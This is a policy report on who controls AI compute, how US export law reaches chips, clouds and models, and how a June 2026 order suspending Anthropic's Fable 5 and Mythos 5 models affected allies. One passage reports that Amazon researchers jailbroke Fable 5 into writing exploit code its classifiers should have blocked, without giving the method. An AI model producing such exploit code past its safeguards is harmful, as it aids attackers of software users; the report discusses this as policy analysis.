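# How control over compute affects alliance trust and great-power politics

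## What compute is, who holds it and how access can be cut

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In policy writing, the word also covers the specialised chips that supply this power, the data centres that house them and the electricity those centres use. Training produces a model from data before release. Each use of the finished model, called inference, requires further compute. Training and inference cost so much at the frontier (the level of the most capable models at a given time) that only a handful of companies stay there, nearly all American or Chinese.

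Most other governments, including close American allies, get advanced AI from those companies or run it on their hardware. This dependence raises the questions of whether control of compute could become one of the main sources of power between states, and how allies' trust changes when one of them can cut off something the others need.

### The AI stack and its chokepoints

An AI service depends on a series of industries, each supplying the next, which practitioners call the AI stack. A short version of the stack lists chipmaking machines, chips, data centres, cloud services and models. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides it more finely, into 14 layers and 137 inputs, including helium. The number of suppliers at a layer matters more for power politics than the layer's size. A chokepoint is a layer with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny others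 what they supply.

Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, are the clearest case of a chokepoint. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which are used to make the most advanced chips. Canon and Nikon of Japan compete only in older deep ultraviolet machines, according to *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), an article from Clingendael, a Dutch institute of international relations. The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports, but the machines contain critical American components. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes how Washington has threatened to withhold these components to press the Dutch into refusing licences for China.

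The machines go to chip factories, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most leading-edge chips. Clingendael puts its share of the most advanced chips at more than 90%. Späth puts it at 92%, based partly on a 2021 study, with Samsung in South Korea making most of the rest. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, chose to measure TSMC's advanced wafers, TSMC's packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the critical components of AI chips.

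High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. South Korean companies supply most of it. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an unsigned web page whose numbers are best taken as rough, gives SK Hynix about 57–62% of the market and Samsung about 22%. China's production of AI chips depends partly on access to foreign memory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get that memory.

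Nvidia dominates chip design, with a market share that Clingendael puts as high as 84%. Its position owes much to CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for other kinds of computing. Design is a weaker chokepoint than lithography, because Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and AMD sells a competing line. But all of these companies are American, so a European buyer that switches from Nvidia to one of them still depends on a supplier under US jurisdiction.

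Most rich countries can build data centres, given time. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large AI data centre takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips in the United States and about 42 months in Germany, where grid connections are slow. Renting out computing power is a more concentrated business, led by a handful of very large cloud companies known as hyperscalers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest. Späth argues that a dependent state keeps some bargaining power where several firms compete, but that under a monopoly it can only accept dependence or go without. That seems right for prices and contract terms, but competition offers less protection against a government order, since all three companies are under US jurisdiction.

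Models are the top layer of the stack. American and Chinese companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked ones, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS. Späth names France's Mistral as the one exception among the leaders. Other countries can partly avoid depending on these companies because some developers publish their models' trained parameters, and anyone with enough compute can run these open-weight models without asking the developer. Governments already build on them. Of the 25 national model projects in the CNAS index that disclose what they built on, 14 used Meta's Llama family.

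China has one strong position of its own, at the bottom of the supply chain. By Späth's figures, it refines about 90% of the world's rare earth elements, which chips and other electronics need.

### Who holds the world's compute

An analysis that Epoch AI published in June 2025 put roughly 75% of the performance of large AI clusters in the United States, 15% in China and around 5% in the European Union. It is the source of the common statement that the United States and China hold about 90% of the world's AI compute. The figure describes where the machines are located. CNAS writes that 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI "is in" the two countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites the CNAS index for the statement that two countries "control" about 90%, which is a larger claim that the underlying data do not establish.

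The data are also incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which presented the dataset, estimates that it covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, but describes the overall distribution as broadly representative. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the figures for China as a lower bound because so little is public about its systems.

A newer estimate, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, uses customs records to trace where advanced AI chips go after packaging, since nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for that step. It found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The combined 82% suggests that the familiar figure of 90% is somewhat high. The American share is rising, however. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, an article on the estimate by the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026),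 reports that the United States received 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and the foreign cloud capacity that Chinese firms rent. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google's quarter of the world total was about 5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total near 20 million, so adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share to about 8%.

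| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of known large clusters, 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | Späth, from Epoch AI data |
| Location of compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Ownership by computing power, end of 2025 | 71% (five firms alone) | just over 5% | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |

China's share of the world's AI compute also depends on the unit of measurement. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures Epoch AI's ownership data in gigawatts of electrical power, which raises the Chinese share to around 11%. Counting data centres, by contrast, understates the US share. The United States has around three-quarters of the AI compute but only 45% of the world's data centres (5,427), according to a tally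 cited in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five top American developers used in December 2025, from about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI down to 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. The five median estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of the world total. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or runs services such as advertising and content recommendation. So a country's share of the world's AI chips is a loose guide to how much frontier AI it could produce next month.

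The choice of measure hardly changes the result for American allies. The European Union hosts less than 5% of high-performance AI compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana.

### Location, ownership and jurisdiction

Saying that a country controls compute can mean that the machines are on its territory, that its companies own them, or that its law binds the owners. A country may have one of these forms of control without the others. Liu and Turobov link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one position is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov write that "neither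 connection alone establishes government control."

The state where the machines are located can inspect them, tax them, cut their power or send in the police. The owner decides who may log in, what software runs and which customers get priority when capacity is short. A state with legal authority over the owner can order it to use those powers in a particular way, wherever the machines are.

An American hyperscaler might own a data centre in Frankfurt that runs on Nvidia chips, and a German hospital group might rent time there to use an American company's model. A count by location would treat this compute as German, and a count by use would assign it to the hospitals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* would count it as American, because it credits rented capacity to the cloud company. It does not try to record where the chips are, though it notes that American hyperscalers often build abroad.

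If Washington ordered the parent company to stop serving the hospitals, the company's engineers could close the accounts from the United States. A German court could order the local subsidiary to keep the service going, and the company would have to decide which government to disobey. If Berlin seized the site, it would gain the halls, the power connection and the chips, but not necessarily the passwords, the cloud software or the people who maintain it. The model might never have been in the building. The site's location would matter mostly because Germany could threaten the company's property and German business, but that would not keep the service running on the day of the cutoff.

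If the German state had bought the building and the chips itself, no American cloud company could lock it out. CNAS cautions that a national data centre of this kind merely moves a country's exposure to a different layer of American technology, and replacement chips would indeed still come from Nvidia or another American designer. But losing chip supplies takes effect slowly, while losing cloud access takes effect at once, so state ownership would give Germany more time to respond even if it remained dependent on American technology.

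### How American export law reaches goods made abroad

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before a technology goes to foreign people or places. The main US authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department applies through regulations. These regulations get much of their force from applying outside the United States as well.

US export controls still apply to American goods after they leave the country. They cover re-export from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so a foreign owner who wants to resell controlled equipment may need permission from the US government. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

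Goods made abroad come under the same rules by two main routes, the first of which is American content. A foreign product that contains more than a set share of controlled American parts, normally 25% by value, needs an American licence for restricted destinations. For some products Washington has lowered this threshold, known as the *de minimis* level, to zero. Späth reports that it did so after China began stockpiling ASML's older machines, and describes the result as authority over products with no obvious American link. A zero threshold still requires some controlled American content, but any amount is enough, so the requirement makes little difference for a complicated machine.

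The other route is the foreign direct product rule, which can bring an item made entirely abroad under American control if American technology, software or equipment went into producing it and it is bound for a listed country or company. Advanced chip factories everywhere use some American tools, so the rule applies widely. In December 2024 Washington barred exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, whether American or foreign-made, as The Star's *Chip war* (2024) reported. The ban therefore applied even to a South Korean company selling this memory from a South Korean factory to a Chinese customer.

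American officials cannot inspect a factory in South Korea at will, and foreign companies comply with American export controls mainly because they could otherwise lose American suppliers, customers and bank accounts. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that American companies generally may not supply, and it added 140 Chinese semiconductor businesses in a single month. Companies also risk fines. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a vendor's briefing, cites a Reuters report that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over chips that ended up with Huawei. Allies also pass controls of their own, as the Netherlands and Japan did for chipmaking equipment in 2023. Chips still reach China illegally despite these measures, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of all the compute in the country.

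Woodward and Rogoyski trace how US export controls have expanded in steps. In October 2022, the controls first covered advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The same framework sorted countries into tiers, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. Remote access, which means using chips or models over a network without possessing them, had generally not counted as an export. That began to change in June 2026, and a November 2026 rule also addresses remote access.

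The department can act without a published rule by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter, which notifies it that a particular transaction now requires a licence. Nobody else gets notice or a chance to comment.

### Means of denial and their speed

Refusing a chip licence takes effect slowly, because it stops new deliveries but leaves a country's existing chips running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, so a fleet with no new supply could remain useful for some time. It would fall behind much sooner than it wore out. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new global computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If the world's total stock grew at that pace, a country that kept every machine running but could add none would lose half its share every nine months and have about a sixteenth of its original share after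 three years.

Denial further up the supply chain takes even longer to have an effect. If a lithography machine never arrives, the factory loses chips it would have made a year or more later. Withholding spare parts affects the same factory sooner, because machines already in use need them. Späth finds that American restrictions have recently extended to parts and tools.

All this assumes that nobody can switch off an installed chip remotely, but suspicion that someone can already affects policy. In 2025 the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged remote shutoff capability in its chips (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2025). Nvidia denies that it exists. A buyer has trouble confirming or disproving such a denial, and a government that cannot check may decide to buy elsewhere.

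Closing a cloud account takes effect the same day. The customer loses the machines and, unless it has kept copies elsewhere, its data and working systems. A provider can do this without a government order, because its terms of service can set the conditions for suspending an account (Marciniak, 2026, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*). The customer can move to another provider, but the move is expensive for an organisation that has fitted its data, security procedures and staff training to one cloud, and it takes weeks that a hospital or a ministry may not have. If the closure follows from an American government order, the other two large cloud providers may be under the same order.

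Withdrawing a model is even quicker when users reach it over the internet, because they have no copy that would keep working. The developer of an open-weight model can withhold the next version, but it cannot take back copies that others have already downloaded. Customers who lose access to a closed model are also unlikely to have a claim for damages. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer worldwide after a letter from the Commerce Department. Writing about that shutdown, Woodward and Rogoyski observe that ordinary continuity planning covers a supplier that fails, whereas in this case the supplier was working normally and obeying the law.

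## The June 2026 order that took two American models away from allies

The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. The episode has still become the standard example in arguments about dependence on American AI. It was the first time the government had used export law to stop people from using a model already in use, and allies got no exemption.

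### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. The two share the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and block those that could help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected partners use Anthropic's strongest model to find software flaws before attackers do.

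The White House was already uneasy about who those partners were. Two anonymous officials told the Washington Post that the administration had been considering export controls for several weeks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations for approval and then added 50 more without promptly telling officials. The additions included SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access over alleged ties to China, which Anthropic did immediately. SK Telecom denies the ties. It has only seven employees in China, although its parent, SK Group, has extensive interests there.

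The order followed a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its compute suppliers. Amazon's researchers had asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit them. Getting a model to do something its safeguards should block is called a jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the finding to the administration.

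Tense calls followed between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that the order was probably a misunderstanding.

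Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) records the first failure at 9:59 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. The error message recommended an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8.

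### Why a rule about nationality shut out everyone

Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The order did not require a general shutdown. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Freifeld and Shepardson in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

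Blocking whole countries by internet address would not have satisfied the order, because it also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. A French engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa was a foreign national under the rules, while a French colleague with permanent residence was not. To comply user by user, Anthropic would have needed to know each person's citizenship and immigration status. Many customers also reached Fable 5 through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic said it suspended both models for all users because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

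The rule also worked against its own purpose. Rozenshtein pointed out that barring foreign employees from the model could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair it. When Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, he replaced the nationality test with a list of approved organisations and allowed their foreign employees to use the model. Anthropic could apply the new rule easily because it only had to check which organisation held an account.

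### A new use of export law

The first commentators had to guess at the order's legal basis because neither side had published the letter. Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The American law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agree that Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act, lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the Commerce Department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used the power to impose interim controls.

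Lutnick invoked the risk of diversion, but he did not explain which military use the models would serve or mention specific evidence. This is consistent with both press accounts, which seem to disagree about whether he gave a reason. Reuters reported that he acted out of fear of diversion to Chinese or Russian military intelligence, whereas *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by News Times, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions.

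Lawyers found the order novel mainly because nothing obviously leaves the country when someone uses Fable 5. The user sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and the technology industry had relied on those opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the department lacked the power that Lutnick used five months later.

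The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If a Chinese laboratory can extract much of a model's ability this way, access does transfer some of the technology. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of doing this. *Harvard Law Review*'s essay finds the argument weak because the same regulations exempt a similar case. The rule on showing technology to foreigners inside the United States covers a program's source code (the version programmers write) but not the compiled version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can use the compiled version to reconstruct something like the source.

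Rozenshtein suggested another route, which is to treat some of the model's answers as controlled technology. Instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. He considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But the letter covered the models as a whole without specifying any outputs, and most of what Fable 5 produced had nothing to do with weapons.

The geographical scope is the hardest part to defend. The military intelligence rule concerns a short list of adversaries, but Lutnick used it to require licences for users in Canada, Britain and every other country. Mayer Brown calls that reach "without precedent". The letter did not argue that Chinese agents would log in from places such as Toronto, a concern that could make a blanket rule a sensible precaution. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things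 that the department had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, leaving the legal question unresolved.

The order also went through less review than a licence application, which normally goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that "is-informed" letters do not need those departments' approval and that this one had no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). The State Department, which has the closest responsibility for alliances, therefore had no formal role in a decision that affected all of them.

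### Who got which model back, and when

Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, released Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex. Under the terms quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), those organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees no longer needed a licence. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The annex covered more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5, the weaker version that most people had been using, stayed offline.

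In his third letter, dated 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Some later accounts understate this change. S&P Global wrote in July that the department had "partially reversed" the restriction, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* mentions the lifting of controls only for Fable 5.

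The confusion probably arose because Mythos 5 did not return to everyone who was legally free to use it. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it had restored the model to some American organisations and was still coordinating with the government on wider access, including for international partners. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing it only in September, after months of talks.

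| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General release | A small group of selected partners |
| 12 June, evening | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 listed US organisations, including their foreign employees |
| 30 June | Licence requirement ends | Licence requirement ends |
| 1 July | General release again | US organisations, with wider access still under discussion |
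| September | General release | ENISA begins testing |

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and a share of its compute for testing. It also trained a new classifier that in more than 99% of cases blocks the technique Amazon found, but that refuses harmless programming requests more often.

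### What allied leaders said and did

The European Commission responded on 14 June. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the cybersecurity risk a shared challenge and said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, said the next day that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

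Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, avoided blaming Washington. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). In his view, the mistake would be to accept the situation and fail to diversify. A country with one supplier is exposed whether the supplier's government is hostile or merely careful, so his argument doesn't depend on American motives.

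President Emmanuel Macron of France was sharper at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June. He welcomed the American admission that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He also warned that American AI companies would lose value if their government could switch off access at will.

Other politicians went further. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists others who joined the call for European AI, from Gabriel Attal of Macron's own party to the nationalists Jordan Bardella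 in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. These politicians agree on little else, so the demand for technological sovereignty (the practical ability to keep essential technology running and choose its terms) came from more than one political camp.

Governments' actions were more modest than these statements. Britain asked for an exemption for its nationals and companies, but a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The Commission opened talks with the White House about access. Macron promised more public money for French AI companies. South Korea moved closer to Anthropic. While both models were still offline, its science ministry and Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding that named SK Telecom as a local partner.

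None of these steps moved a contract from an American supplier to another supplier. The order cannot have caused two larger policies often included in accounts of the reaction, the Commission's technological sovereignty package and Canada's national AI strategy, because both came out before 12 June, though it may have made them easier to defend.

### Kill switch or hasty reply

Woodward and Rogoyski give the strongest case for treating the order as proof of a kill switch, meaning the power to stop a service that others rely on. They argue that the order showed Washington can withdraw a commercial model by administrative order without notice, that it did so without published criteria or exceptions for allies, and that the precedent is unlikely to stay limited to one company or one administration. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, drew a similar conclusion within three days.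 Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the order as a step towards the "practical normalisation" of cut-offs from foreign services.

There is very strong evidence that the US government can cut off access to American models. One letter ended users' access to a model worldwide in an evening, and the letter that restored it left the underlying authority in place. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

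American officials describe the order as an emergency measure that happened to affect allies. *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026) reports that one official told the New York Post it would be "completely illogical" to exempt any country, even a G7 ally, because the aim was to make the models safe for all users worldwide. Sacks's account supports this, because if officials first asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it altogether, they were prepared to take it away from Americans too. If export law was the only means of stopping a dangerous model quickly, officials would have had to write a rule about foreigners whatever their motive.

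This defence depends partly on how dangerous the flaw was. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic tried the same task on its older and smaller models and on competitors' products, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but around 80 cybersecurity specialists, including executives at Nvidia and Adobe, also urged the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". The order therefore looks disproportionate to the flaw, which could mean that the decision was hasty or that the flaw was partly a pretext.

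If the stated reason for the order was a pretext, the more likely target was Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme hawkishness about national security. Two later events make a vendetta seem less likely. On 19 June Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", and a week later its main rival, OpenAI, released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners approved by the government.

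*The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, treats the episode mainly as volatile policy. Volatility explains the missing review, the sweeping scope and the quick reversal better than a plan to discipline allies would. A government coercing its allies also normally demands something of them, but the concessions that ended this dispute came from Anthropic, not from Britain, France or Canada.

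Nationality did play a part, though, once the emergency had passed. On 26 June Lutnick judged the safeguards good enough for more than 100 American organisations, including their foreign employees, but allied governments and companies still had to wait. A Briton could use Mythos 5 if employed by one of these organisations, but not to defend a hospital network in Leeds. For four days Washington was sorting users by the nationality of their employer, and it could no longer justify this by saying the model was unsafe for everyone. The earlier request about SK Telecom also shows that officials were willing to single out a company from an allied country, although their stated concern was China.

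The episode is therefore good evidence that Washington will accept harm to allies as a side effect of a security decision, and that Britain's close relationship with the United States did not exempt it. It provides very little evidence about whether Washington would deliberately cut off an ally to win a dispute over trade or defence, because no such dispute was involved.

Events since then have been just as hard to interpret. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Next Web, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist in line with the administration. However, Anthropic has not explained its decision, and the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

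## The case for an American-led system that allies join

Eleven days after the June order, with both Anthropic models still offline, the US State Department published *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, an essay against building alternatives to American AI. In it, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, mainly responds to United Nations officials who want every country to own an "irreducible minimum" of computers, data and models. He argues that the AI stack costs too much to build many times over, that a shared system led by American companies would be better and cheaper, and that countries that refuse it will end up buying from China. The Trump administration makes much the same case to its allies.

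### The argument against duplication

Helberg starts from a view common among Silicon Valley investors. A company that copies an existing product enters a crowded market and sees its profit shrink towards zero, while a company that makes something new has the market to itself. He applies this to states. If forty governments each fund a national cloud and model, he argues, they will spend billions in markets too small to support even one such company, and American companies will have moved on by the time the copies are ready.

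The economic case rests on fixed costs, since training a model costs the same however many people use it. If training costs $1 billion, one developer serving forty countries pays that once, whereas forty national developers pay $40 billion in total for models that do roughly the same job, and each has on average a fortieth of the customers. Kilcoyne (2026), in *The Sane Insanity of Digital Sovereignty*, argues that Europe cannot reproduce hyperscale cloud services or frontier AI through industrial policy alone. The German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* warns that technological sovereignty could cost Europe more than €4 trillion while it is also trying to rearm, though that figure covers far more than AI.

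The argument that allies would duplicate American work is much stronger for models than for data centres. A hospital's requests need about the same processing power in Frankfurt as in Virginia, so a German-owned data centre duplicates nothing as long as customers keep it busy, though it may well cost more to run. Open-weight models weaken the argument further, because a government can adapt a published model without paying to train one from scratch.

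Helberg keeps the idea of sovereignty but redefines it as the ability to help invent the next technology. He says each country would keep its own "learning loop", meaning the knowledge its companies and institutions build up by using AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, concedes more. In remarks that the German Marshall Fund quotes, he called complete self-containment unrealistic but described strategic autonomy as "a necessity for independent nations". An ally could agree with both men and still want its hospitals to keep working if its supply of technology were cut off. Helberg does not address that concern, because he writes only about who invents the technology.

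His best example is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. The United States had no large maker of 5G radio equipment, so American companies bought it from allies and concentrated on the software and cloud services that run over the networks. This worked, but American network operators can choose among Ericsson in Sweden, Nokia in Finland and Samsung in South Korea, the main suppliers outside China, and all three countries' governments need American goodwill. European buyers of frontier AI also have several companies to choose from, but nearly all of those companies are subject to the US government.

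### China as the other supplier

Supporters say a country leaving the American system would not become independent. The German Marshall Fund's article argues that the practical short-term substitutes at scale are overwhelmingly Chinese, and that the two dependencies carry different risks. American companies can fight their government in court, and Microsoft has said it would sue if ordered to suspend its European cloud. A 2017 law requires Chinese companies to assist their country's intelligence services. American companies would also lose money and customers by cutting off Europe. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, adds that a White House determined to coerce allies has less self-destructive ways to do it.

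The legal difference is real, but courts are slow. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, and a later court victory would not have helped anyone who needed the model that night. The comparison also fits some Chinese products better than others. A Chinese cloud provider can hand over data or close an account. Beijing has no such control over a Chinese open-weight model running on a European server, although the model could still contain political bias or hidden flaws.

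### Exporting AI as a package

The administration's commercial answer to Chinese competition is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. Groups of American companies propose a "full-stack" package to the Commerce Department for a particular country or region. Each package includes chips, servers, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or farming. The companies must explain who would build, own and run the data centres. Officials then choose priority packages, which can receive diplomatic help and federal loans, guarantees or insurance. The companies must still comply with export controls.

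This could help a government that has money but few engineers able to fit the layers together. It also has a strategic purpose, since a customer that buys the chips, cloud and model together has less reason to consider a Chinese model. The administration's AI Action Plan sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which is in tension with Kratsios's statements about autonomy for other countries.

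There is little evidence yet that the programme has changed what countries buy. The Commerce Department's March 2026 guidance for it does not mention the State Department's own initiative for many of the same countries, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. Neither Helberg nor the German Marshall Fund's article names a country that has taken a complete package. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) reports growing numbers of American chips in Latin America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, but Nvidia and the cloud companies had ample reason to sell there without a federal programme.

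### What Pax Silica's members have promised

Pax Silica, the State Department's initiative, is a coalition meant to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, so the two totals match if ITIF leaves out Taiwan. Bean supports the initiative but reports that critics find its membership inconsistent because Canada has not joined.

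The *Pax Silica Declaration* binds its signatories to very little. They say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. Most of the other sentences begin with phrases such as "we recognize" or "we encourage". The text contains no quantities or deadlines, and no procedure for a member that loses access. *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish foreign policy institute, calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new chip policy. When journalists asked Helberg in December what members would have to do, he mentioned information sharing but gave few other details, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*. The signatories also endorse "reducing excessive dependencies". Washington presumably meant dependencies on China, but a European minister could quote the same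 words to defend buying fewer American services.

Two further documents followed in 2026, and membership differs between them.

| Document | Date | Signatories | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at launch, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperation on supply chains; an effort to give partners access to AI technology |
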